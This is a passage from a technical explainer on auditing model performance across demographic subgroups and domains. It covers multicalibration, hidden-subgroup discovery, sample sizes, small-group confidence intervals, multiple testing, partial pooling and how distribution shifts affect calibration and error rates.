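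In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find the group with the largest fairness violation. One team trained classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected characteristics. Training alternated between a learner, which reduced errors, and an auditor, which used linear regression to find the group with the largest violation. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups and were still useful predictors.

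### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) studies models that predict probabilities, which are calibrated if outcomes happen as often as the model predicts. A lender's model can be calibrated for a large group and still treat many of its members badly. If it gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average repayment rate, its predictions there are calibrated, but reliable borrowers get the same low score as everyone else.

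Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, for every group in a large collection. The collection can include any group above a minimum size that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four recorded attributes, which need not include race or sex. If one of these rules picks out the reliable borrowers in a neighbourhood, a model that gives each of them the neighbourhood's average score violates multicalibration.

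The definition leaves out groups that an auditor could identify only after seeing the outcomes, such as people who did better than predicted. Those people may just have been lucky.

The method can start from any existing model. It looks for people in one group who have the same prediction but whose average outcome differs from it, corrects their predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles the data requirement and multiplies the running time by a thousand. Greater precision also requires more data, and halving α multiplies the data requirement by about 45. These are upper bounds, and a faster search is possible if weak agnostic learning is easy for the chosen collection.

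Correcting a model in this way raises its average squared error by less than 6α, so a tight tolerance costs little accuracy.

A model can satisfy multicalibration but violate the rule on false positive rates. For example, Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A calibrated model would predict a higher average risk for Ashkenazi Jews and might also give them more false positives, which could violate the rule.

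### Crossing groups with domains

Both approaches work mathematically for any recorded attribute, so a collection can include groups defined by hospital or scanner as well as by race or sex. A team that wants to print the results in a table will soon have too many cells.

Suppose a team has 12,000 X-rays covering five hospitals, three types of scanner, two sexes and four age bands. Crossing all four attributes gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 cells, with an average of 100 images each. If one patient in ten has the disease, the team must estimate how many cases the model misses from about ten sick patients per cell.

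Real cells also differ in size. Suppose one hospital supplied 5% of the 12,000 images, one scanner took 10% and one age band makes up 10%. If these characteristics are unrelated and the sexes are balanced, the cell for women with all three has 12,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3 images. In practice each hospital owns particular scanners, so some cells will be empty.

Crossing only two characteristics at a time gives 71 groups, and even the breakdown with the fewest images per cell, hospital by age band, averages 600. But pairs can hide a pattern just as single characteristics can. For example, if there are three yes-or-no characteristics, with all eight combinations equally common, and a model errs on 20% of people with an odd number of yeses and on nobody else, every two-way table will show a 10% error rate in every cell.

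Since no fixed depth of crossing is safe, a team needs a rule for when to stop. A reasonable one is to settle a short list in advance and leave the other combinations to a search:

1. Before seeing any results, list the single characteristics and domains that have a legal, historical or practical reason to be there.
2. Add a pair only if someone can explain why the two might interact, as dark skin and bad lighting might in border photographs.
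3. Fix a minimum cell size, which depends on how wide an error bar the team can accept. Publish the count for any cell that falls below it.
4. Search the remaining combinations with an algorithm on one part of the data, then test what it finds on another part.

Barocas and colleagues advise designers to document such choices and the reasons for them. This documentation also lets readers tell which results the team planned to look for and which came from the search.

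### Clustering images without using the records

Some discovery methods need no labelled characteristics at all. The chest X-ray study *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 images, then sorted other images into groups:

1. Run each image through CLIP, a general-purpose network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists.
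2. Add the tested model's own score for how likely the heart is to be enlarged.
3. Fit a clustering algorithm to 22,263 images so that each cluster contains images with similar lists and similar scores. This produced 15 clusters.
4. Assign 22,281 new images to the clusters and compare the model's performance on each cluster with its performance on the rest.
5. Check which recorded characteristics are unusually common in each cluster.

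The original version of the method, Domino, also uses the correct diagnoses in step 3, so its clusters can contain similar images on which the model makes similar errors. The 2026 team left the diagnoses out so that hospitals could use the method before anyone had confirmed them.

As a check, the team added two artificial marks to some X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and trained a model that learned to rely on them. The method separated all four combinations of marks. Breaking down the results by one mark alone missed much larger gaps caused by the other. This was an easier test than real data because the marks were easy to see.

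The team hypothesized that characteristics such as age and sex often show small gaps because they are not the main factors that affect a model's performance. In the table, sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected.

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 48% |
| Women | 87% | 46% |
| Aged up to 60 | 91% | 51% |
| Aged over 60 | 84% | 45% |
| Body mass index over 40 | 81% | 47% |
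| Cluster A5: positive predictions | 61% | 98% |
| Cluster A10: includes many pacemakers | 76% | 77% |
| Cluster A0: men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% |
| Cluster A4: support devices, otherwise unexplained | 89% | 39% |
| Cluster A14: support devices, otherwise unexplained | 91% | 15% |

Accuracy varied more across the clusters than across the labelled groups, mostly because of A5. The clustering uses the model's scores, so A5 consists almost entirely of images the model classified as positive. Its 61% accuracy mainly measures how often those classifications were right, which is useful to know but doesn't show how well the model performs on a particular kind of patient. Without A5, accuracy across the clusters ranges from 76% to 92% (the paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 90%), a spread of 16 points, compared with 14 for the labelled groups.

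Sensitivity still varies much more across the remaining clusters (10% to 77%) than across the labelled groups (39% to 60%). Sorting by score partly guarantees this too, because the model will have missed any enlarged hearts in a cluster of low-scoring images. Each labelled group also used only one characteristic, so the study does not show that clusters reveal more than crossed groups such as older women with pacemakers.

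### Splitting patients with a tree

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search recorded characteristics instead, which gives every group a description. Their "unfairness tree" splits the patients repeatedly:

1. Line the patients up by one characteristic, such as age. Moving from youngest to oldest, keep a running total of actual deaths and another of predicted deaths, each as a share of its final total. If the model is equally well calibrated at every age, the two totals rise together. Record the largest distance between them.
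2. Shuffle the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to see how large that distance gets by chance.
3. Do the same for every other characteristic and choose the one with the strongest evidence of a difference. If none passes a significance test that allows for the number of characteristics, stop.
4. Split the patients at the value where the difference is largest, then repeat the process within each part, down to a maximum of five levels.

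In simulations with no real difference, the tree made a false split in about 5% of runs, as intended. With a large difference and 1,000 patients, it split in 94% of runs.

However, this procedure would probably miss the pattern in the race and sex table. Neither characteristic shows a difference by itself there, so the tree would have no basis for its first split. The simulations did not test this case, because every simulated interaction came with differences in the single characteristics too. Even with those differences present, the tree recovered interactions less often than single characteristics.

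Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, a 15-country trial from the early 1990s. They used 20% of the patients to train six models that predict death within 30 days, 60% to grow the trees and 20% to check the results. Each patient had received one of two drugs, so the method estimated what would have happened if all had received the same drug.

All six models looked similar overall, but the trees found groups for which they were poorly calibrated. One widely used type of model underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the US who had no previous cardiovascular disease and whose treatment took a long time to bring relief. It overestimated the risk for a group of 5,993 US patients with milder symptoms. Most groups combined three or more characteristics. The calibration trees repeatedly split on whether the patient had enrolled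 in the US, so a search can produce groups defined partly by domain even if nobody planned it.

Many of the patterns reappeared in the held-out patients. Ignoring groups with fewer than 50 patients made the results more stable without discarding too many groups. Neher and Wolfson still call the estimates exploratory, because a search for large gaps tends to select groups whose gaps are exaggerated by chance.

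Age and sex were among the characteristics that the trees selected most consistently, which is a reason to keep them in a report. Age also mattered in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study that predicted deaths among intensive care patients and tested its model on 9,806 cases. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, while differences between the sexes were modest. That study did not search for hidden groups, so its data may contain larger gaps, and it did not correct for the number of comparisons. In the X-ray study, accuracy also differed more between the age groups (seven points) than between the sexes (one point). The hypothesis about labelled characteristics therefore fits sex better than age.

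### Groups without names

The women who sued General Motors knew they were Black women, and so did the company. But a patient in cluster A14 can't know they are in it, so they can't complain on behalf of the others. Doctors can't recognise the cluster either, because it has the same description as A4. Yet the model detects 39% of enlarged hearts in one cluster and 15% in the other.

A group's description can also mislead. The model misses nine in ten enlarged hearts in A0, which the X-ray team describes as men with a high body mass index, and the team suggests sending such patients to a specialist. But among all patients with a body mass index over 40, men and women together, the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts, the same as for patients overall. Body mass index and sex probably explain only part of what the images in A0 have in common.

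Software can still assign patients to a cluster that people can't recognise. Assigning a new patient to A14 takes only the image and the model's score, whereas membership of an OODSelect subset depends on the correct diagnosis. A hospital could therefore refer everyone in A14 to a specialist without knowing why the model fails there. Cluster labels can also help improve the model. When the team retrained it to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

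A second auditor might not find the same clusters. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, they found gaps of similar size but in different groups. Four of the 15 new clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none of the originals. These differences make it hard to hold a developer to a promise about any one cluster. By contrast, a regulator can require a minimum accuracy for women over 60 and expect every auditor to test roughly the same people.

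Named groups also depend on how people define them. Creager and colleagues cite work by Hanna and colleagues on how hard it can be to define sensitive attributes such as race. In the intensive care study, the predicted risks were off by about three percentage points for patients whose race was "Other or Unknown". There were 1,826 of these patients, about twice the number of Black patients, but we can learn almost nothing from the label about who they were.

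Domains have a similar problem, because the ones built into a dataset are not always the most useful for training. When Creager and colleagues trained models to ignore colour in images of coloured digits, they got better results with domains inferred from an earlier model's behaviour than with the dataset's own.

Results by race or by hospital are still worth reporting, because people make claims and decisions using those categories. The report should also state who assigned each label and which options they had, because a patient filling in a form and a clerk judging by appearance may put the same person in different groups.

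## Building the test set and measuring small groups

Once a team has listed its groups and domains, it needs enough labelled examples of each. The practical order is to decide how many examples each group needs, sample evenly to reach that number, and then obtain the labels. The team should also record how common each group is where people will use the system.

### How many examples each group needs

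Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warns that many tests of clinical models on new data are too small to give reliable answers, and recommends working out the sample size from the precision wanted instead of using a rule of thumb. For accuracy, a standard approximation is:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the expected accuracy, *n* is the number of examples, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a model that is about 90% accurate, 35 examples give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, 138 give 5 points and 384 give 3 points. The team needs that many examples in every group.

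Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% accuracy in one group to 80% in another, a team needs about 200 examples from each. To detect a drop to 85%, it needs about 680 from each. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so if one patient in ten has it, the team needs ten times as many patients to compare sensitivity.

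These formulas assume that the examples are independent. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the recordings from the study of five commercial speech recognisers. The 4,282 snippets of speech came from only 105 speakers. When the team treated every snippet as independent, the data seemed to show that race and gender interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. When the team first averaged each speaker's snippets, the confidence intervals became much wider and the data no longer supported an interaction.

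The same problem arises with repeated scans of one patient or a burst of photographs from one camera. It is worse for claims about domains in general. A test on 10,000 patients from three hospitals can measure performance at those hospitals precisely, but it has a sample size of only three for estimating how performance varies across other hospitals.

### Sampling evenly and keeping the real shares

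A random sample roughly reproduces the population's proportions, so it contains few examples of small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a kidney injury dataset with 20,413 patients. A random sample of 511 would contain about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, even though the full dataset has 508 Asian patients. With 13 patients, the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% is about 16 points.

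Testing equal numbers from each group measures the gap between them more precisely for the same number of labels. Suppose a team can label 1,000 examples, the model is about 90% accurate, and one group makes up 5% of the population. With a proportional sample of 50 and 950, the team can measure the accuracy gap between that group and everyone else to within 8.5 points. Splitting the sample 500 and 500 reduces that margin to 3.7 points.

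Sutariya and Petersen sampled this way when testing a chest X-ray model. They drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all available images if there were fewer than 35. The test set had 1,757 images in total. The model's average area under the ROC curve was 0.84 on validation data and 0.79 on this test set. They had expected a drop because they designed the test set to be diverse and difficult.

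The pooled score on an evenly sampled test set therefore doesn't estimate how well the model will do in use. To estimate that, the team weights each group's score by its deployment share, meaning the group's share of the people or cases the system will handle.

If a model is 95% accurate for a majority and 75% accurate for a minority, its pooled accuracy is 85% on a test set split evenly between them. If the minority makes up 5% of real cases, the model's accuracy in deployment is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 75 = 94%. For metrics that are not simple averages, the team can weight each example by its group's deployment share divided by its test share, here 1.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. A team that also sampled by diagnosis, as Sutariya and Petersen did, also needs to record how common each diagnosis is within each group.

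The method works equally well for hospitals or cameras already in use. It can't produce a pooled figure for hospitals that haven't bought the system yet, because nobody knows their shares or their scores.

Barocas and colleagues describe four sources of test examples. Reusing an existing dataset is quick, but the dataset may include too few people from small groups. Scraping the web lets a team choose its sources, but the team can rarely ask the people whose data it collects for consent. Data from the system's own users reflect real conditions, but will still include few people from rare groups. Collecting new data directly is the most flexible and most expensive option, and it can burden the disadvantaged people the evaluation is meant to help.

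### Where the labels come from

Asking people is usually the best way to learn which group they belong to, especially where official records may be wrong, as with some people's gender. But some people will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do. The answers also form a sensitive dataset. Barocas and colleagues warn that the mere existence of such a dataset can harm the people in it, and that some may not want the evaluation done at all.

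Annotators can label people without contacting them, as the three annotators and the dermatologist did for Gender Shades. This works better for visible properties, such as skin type, than for social categories, such as race. An annotator who guesses a person's race from a photograph may be wrong, and imposes a label the person never agreed to.

The third option is a proxy, such as estimating each person's probability of belonging to a group from their surname and address. Proxies are inexpensive and require no new questions, but they infer something that people may have chosen not to disclose. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that they can also cause substantial error in a measured gap when a group's average estimated probability is far from its true share of the population. The error also depends on whether the proxy and the model tend to make mistakes on the same people.

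Even a fairly accurate proxy can hide much of the accuracy gap between a small group and a large one. Suppose a test set has 950 people from a majority, for whom a model is 95% accurate, and 50 from a minority, for whom it is 75% accurate. Suppose also that the proxy labels 95% of each group correctly, and that its errors are unrelated to the model's. The people it labels as minority then include about 48 from each group. Measured accuracy for them is 85%, halfway between the two true figures, so the 20-point gap looks like about 10 points.

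Domain labels avoid most of these problems, because the hospital or camera an example came from is a matter of fact, and recording it doesn't require asking anyone about their identity. But a clinic's name can reveal a patient's illness, and a neighbourhood can be a fairly good predictor of race.

### A perfect score on a small group

Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the lighter-skinned South African women in Gender Shades, but there were only about 27 of them. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent examples is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

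upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no errors among 27 people, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 10.5%. The classifier's true error rate for such women could therefore be anywhere from near zero to about one in ten. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 examples with no errors.

*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* contains a more extreme case. Its model predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab, and it was 100% accurate for the four patients aged 40 or over. With only four patients, the upper bound on the error rate is 53%. None of them had responded to the drug, so a model that predicted non-response for everyone would have been just as accurate in this group. Among the 22 patients under 16, accuracy was 91%, but the model missed both patients who did not respond.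 The paper contains no conclusions about fairness based on these groups.

Some common ways of calculating a confidence interval fail in just these cases. With no errors, the margin-of-error formula gives zero. So does the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data to see how much the score varies, because every sample from 27 correct answers contains 27 correct answers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their toolbox for accuracy and similar metrics, still works. For 27 correct answers out of 27, it gives an error rate between 0% and 12.5%. (The upper limit is higher than 10.5% because the interval is two-sided.)

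A confidence interval doesn't require groups to resemble one another, so it works for domains in the same way. But it accounts only for random sampling error. It can't correct for the fact that members of parliament with official portraits are not a random sample of South African women.

Small groups also make real gaps easy to miss. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), its method detected a gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compared two types of clinical model, found that only 57 of its 156 groups were large enough for an adequate test. In the other 99, a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that no difference exists.

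*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes most methods for measuring uncertainty without specifying when to fix the model, monitor it or collect more data. If a team has set a minimum score in advance, a simple rule covers most cases. A group passes if the whole uncertainty interval for its score is above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the minimum, the team needs more data.

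When a small group has no more people to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating it as unresolved and looking for other evidence of harm, such as which features the system uses and what the organisation has done in the past. This approach would have helped the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, whose group was too small for its promotion figures to persuade the court.

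### The worst of twenty

Although a small group's score can be too high by chance, the lowest score among many groups is usually too low. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate in each of 20 domains, and a team tests it on 100 examples from each. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 points, so most scores will fall between 84% and 96%. On average, the team would report a worst-domain accuracy of about 84% and a best of about 95%, an 11-point gap, even though the model is equally accurate in every domain.

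More test data makes the lowest score less misleading. With 1,000 examples per domain, the expected minimum is about 88%. A team can also retest the worst domain on fresh examples, which removes the bias from picking it for its low score. If the domain scored 84% by bad luck, it will probably score about 90% the second time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects the usual summaries of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. Their simulations suggest that a model can appear more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands simply because each language has fewer examples. For the same reason, a larger gap between 50 hospitals than between two sexes doesn't show that the hospital matters more than the patient's sex.

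For the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, they give an exact correction:

expected variance of the measured scores = variance of the true scores + average squared standard error

In the example of 20 domains, the measured scores have an expected variance of 9 squared points, and each score's squared standard error is also 9. Subtracting the squared standard error from the variance leaves zero, which is the true variance between the domains.

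Calculating an interval for the corrected figure is harder, because each bootstrap sample adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the figure from each sample. They tested this on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, 95% intervals without the extra correction never contained the right answer, while intervals with it contained the answer in more than 99% of runs. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

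This correction transfers well to domains. It comes from 1950s statistical work that researchers later used to combine medical studies, with each study as a group. It needs reliable standard errors, but it doesn't assume that the domains are alike. It estimates how much domains vary but doesn't identify the ones where the model performs poorly.

### Testing many groups at once

Finding the groups on which a model performs badly requires testing each one, and every test adds a chance of a false alarm. If the groups don't really differ, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

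The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the study of enlarged hearts, used this rule. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and detects at least as many real differences.

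Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while comparing each group with its complement takes 20. In the heart study, the complement was everyone outside the group. Sutariya and Petersen instead require people who differ on every characteristic, so they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This definition can hide a disparity. The earlier classifier errs on 20% of Black women, 20% of white men and nobody else, so Black women have the same error rate as white men but a much higher one than the 6.7% average for everyone else.

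*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers formal guarantees for certifying groups and for flagging them. An auditor who certifies groups states a limit on how badly the model does for each one, and wants all the limits to hold at once. Flagging means pointing out likely problems, and the auditor can tolerate a few mistakes. Cherian and Candès apply a stricter standard to certification because they consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag.

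To certify groups, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every group, measure how far its result in the new sample is from its original result. Scale this difference by group size, so that the smallest groups don't dominate.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all groups.
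4. Repeat several hundred times. The value that 95% of these largest differences stay below sets the margin for every group.

The procedure uses the largest difference each time, so the limits hold for all the groups together. It also accounts for overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, limits meant to hold 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 examples and 88% with 1,600.

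When flagging groups, Cherian and Candès control the expected share of flags that are false. They applied this method to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants, limiting that expected share to 10%. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. ProPublica's original comparison by race had not singled out this pattern.

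These guarantees assume that the test data are a random sample from a single population, so they hold for hospitals in the sample but not for a new one. Cherian and Candès extend the method to some changes of domain by giving examples different weights. An auditor could then certify a self-driving car for a city with more night driving than the test data, but could not certify it for snow if the data contained none.

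### Metrics that differ when the model doesn't

Some metrics can give two groups different scores even when a model performs equally well on both, for example when it detects 80% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients at each of two hospitals. Sutariya and Petersen list several such metrics to avoid when groups differ in size or base rate.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
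|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 29.6% |
| F1 score | 84.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. It falls at Hospital B because there are far more healthy patients to produce false alarms and far fewer sick ones to detect. The F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, and the area under the precision-recall curve also fall, while accuracy rises. Precision still matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a positive result, but it is a poor way to compare how well the model works at the two hospitals.

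Group size distorts the expected calibration error, a popular measure of whether predicted probabilities match outcomes. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and actual rates. Chance differences can't cancel out, because an absolute difference is never negative. If everyone in a bin has a true and predicted risk of 10%, the predicted and actual rates will differ by an average of about 5 percentage points when the bin holds 20 people and about 0.5 points when it holds 2,000. So a smaller group looks worse calibrated even when its predictions are equally good.

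The toolbox includes a corrected calibration measure and an alternative to the precision-recall curve that adjusts for the base rate. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate either, but groups with similar areas can still have different error rates. On the chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found no significant difference in the area between racial groups, although the model's specificity for the "no finding" label differed significantly. A report should therefore include each group's error rates at the threshold doctors will use.

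### Borrowing strength from other groups

In the 5,000-patient test set that Herlihy and colleagues built from US diabetes records, 2,689 patients were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Teams often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category. Partial pooling keeps them, by moving each group's score towards the overall score:

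adjusted score = overall score + *w* × (group's score − overall score)

*w* = *b*² ÷ (*b*² + *s*²)

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups, which the team estimates from the data, and *s* is the standard error of the group's own score. When a group has less data, its adjusted score depends more on the other groups. Suppose the overall accuracy is 90%, *b* is 5 points and one group scores 72%. With 25 examples, *s* is 9 points, *w* is 0.24 and the adjusted score is 86%. With 400 examples, *w* is 0.83 and the adjusted score is 75%.

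Herlihy and colleagues use a regression for the same purpose. It predicts each group's score from its members' age, sex, ethnicity and other facts, such as how often they had recently been in hospital. A separate term for each group lets its score differ from this prediction, and a penalty keeps that term small unless the data support a larger one. The estimated score for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

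They repeatedly drew test sets from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the true figures. Their regression and two simpler forms of partial pooling were much more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true figure about as often as they should.

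The method makes scores more accurate on average across groups, but it can make an unusual group's score less accurate. In the speech data, it moved the scores of the two most extreme groups, Black men and white women, towards the middle. If a model fails only for Hispanic women over 80, data from six such patients won't be enough for the adjusted score to show the failure, because the pattern in everyone else will outweigh it. Evaluators should publish each group's raw score and sample size beside its adjusted score.

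With that precaution, borrowing between demographic groups is reasonable, since they use the same system in the same places and share many characteristics. Borrowing between hospitals is riskier. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in Germany, adjusts death rates in this way because hospitals with few cases often have extreme rates by chance. But *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, which combines 17 studies of deaths in hospital, finds that the odds of dying are about 10% lower in hospitals that treat many cases. Moving a small hospital's death rate towards the overall average may therefore make the hospital look safer than it is. Moving the rate towards the average for hospitals of similar size would be less risky. Both studies concern hospitals' own results rather than a model's, but the statistical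 problem is the same.

This adjustment can defeat the purpose of a robustness test, because it assumes that a new group resembles the others, which is what the test is supposed to check. Suppose a tumour model is 93% accurate at familiar hospitals, with a standard deviation of 2 points between them, and gets 70% of 50 slides right at a new one. The standard error is 6.5 points, so the new hospital's score gets a weight *w* of 0.09, and the adjusted accuracy is 91%. The raw score has a 95% interval of 56% to 81%, which is wide but far enough below 93% to show that the model does worse there.

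## Working out what a difference between groups means

Once a team has ruled out sampling error, a gap between two groups may mean that the model works less well for one of them, or that one group has more cases that are difficult for any model. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ. A team therefore can't conclude from a gap alone that a model has a defect, or from equal scores alone that it is fair.

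### Easy and hard cases

Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, whichever group they come from. Easy cases make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

Group A's error rate: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%

Group B's error rate: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%

The model makes errors twice as often on group B, although its error rates on easy cases and on hard cases are the same for both groups. A controlled evaluation can show this by reweighting A's cases to match B's mix of easy and hard cases. Each easy case from A then counts half as much as before and each hard case three times as much, which raises A's error rate to 20% and closes the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru's South Africa check was an early, rougher control of this kind.

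Now suppose the model errs on 40% of B's hard cases and everything else stays the same. B's error rate rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 26%, which is 16 points above A's. Reweighting A's cases to match B's mix accounts for 10 of those points and leaves 6 unexplained.

The unexplained part depends on which mix the team uses. If it reweights B to A's mix instead, B's error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12%, only 2 points above A's. Both calculations are correct. They give different results because the model does 10 points worse on B's hard cases than on A's, and hard cases make up 60% of B's mix but only 20% of A's. B's own mix is the natural choice for a team that wants to know how much the model's worse performance raises group B's error rate.

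Equal scores can mislead in the same way. If group C had only easy cases and the model erred on 10% of them, C's error rate would equal A's. But the model would be erring twice as often on C's easy cases as on A's.

Some gaps between groups would remain even with the best possible model. Suppose the available information puts each easy case at a 5% or 95% risk of disease, and each hard case at 30% or 70%. The best possible model always predicts the more likely outcome, and it is still wrong on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. Pfohl and colleagues mostly analyse such ideal models, which give the true probability for each person based on the information they use. More data of the same kind would not close their gaps, but a new blood test might if it showed which of the hard cases were really sick.

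### Four ways groups can differ

How the groups differ determines which metrics show a gap. Pfohl and colleagues first ask whether the features a model uses cause the outcome or result from it. The features are usually causes in prognosis, as when age and cholesterol affect the risk of a future heart attack, and effects in diagnosis, as when pneumonia raises a patient's temperature.

Each direction has two simple kinds of shift. The last two columns of the table describe the best possible model that does not use people's group membership. "Equal error rates" means equal sensitivity and equal specificity. "Not in general" means the model may have the property in particular cases but is not guaranteed to.

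| Kind of shift | Cause and effect | What differs between groups | What is the same | Calibrated for each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | features → outcome | the features | the risk for people with given features | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | features → outcome | the risk for people with given features | the features | Not in general | Not in general |
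| Label shift | outcome → features | the base rate | the features of people with a given outcome | Not in general | Yes |
| Presentation shift | outcome → features | the features of people with a given outcome | the base rate | Not in general | Not in general |

For example, covariate shift occurs if one group is older but a 70-year-old has the same risk in both. Outcome shift occurs if the groups have the same ages but people of the same age have different risks, perhaps because one group breathes more polluted air and nobody recorded it. Label shift occurs if pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Presentation shift occurs if pneumonia is equally common in both groups but causes fever less often in one. Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways.

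If the best model can use group membership, it is calibrated for every group in all four cases, but under label shift it can lose its equal error rates. If pneumonia is more common in group B, a fever is stronger evidence of pneumonia there, so the model should give feverish people in B higher scores. With one threshold for everyone, it then detects more of B's pneumonia cases but also raises more false alarms among B's healthy people.

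The same reasoning applies to domains. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) considers a model that moves between settings with different kinds of patients, such as a general practice and a specialist hospital. If only the mix of patients changes, a well-calibrated prognostic model should stay calibrated, but its discrimination (how well its scores separate people with and without the outcome) may change. Discrimination falls when more patients have risks near 50%, because their outcomes are harder to predict. For a diagnostic model, discrimination holds and calibration changes instead.

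To test this, van Amsterdam reused a review of heart disease models that compared each model's original area under the ROC curve with later results elsewhere. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 later tests were of diagnostic models. The review also had no usable figures on calibration, so half of the theory remained untested. Many diagnostic models use both causes and effects of a disease, such as a patient's age and symptoms, so neither rule fits them exactly.

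### Calibration and equal error rates

When base rates differ, calibration and equal error rates conflict. Suppose a calibrated model gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 80%, and doctors count an 80% score as a positive result. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an 80% score | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a 20% score | 500 | 900 |
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 260 |
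| Sensitivity | 80% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

In group A, 80% of the 500 high scorers and 20% of the 500 low scorers are sick, which is 400 + 100 = 500 people. The model detects the 400 who have high scores. In group B, 80 + 180 = 260 people are sick, and the model detects the 80 who have high scores. People with the same score are equally likely to be sick in both groups, and accuracy is equal, but the model detects 80% of the sick people in group A and about 31% in group B.

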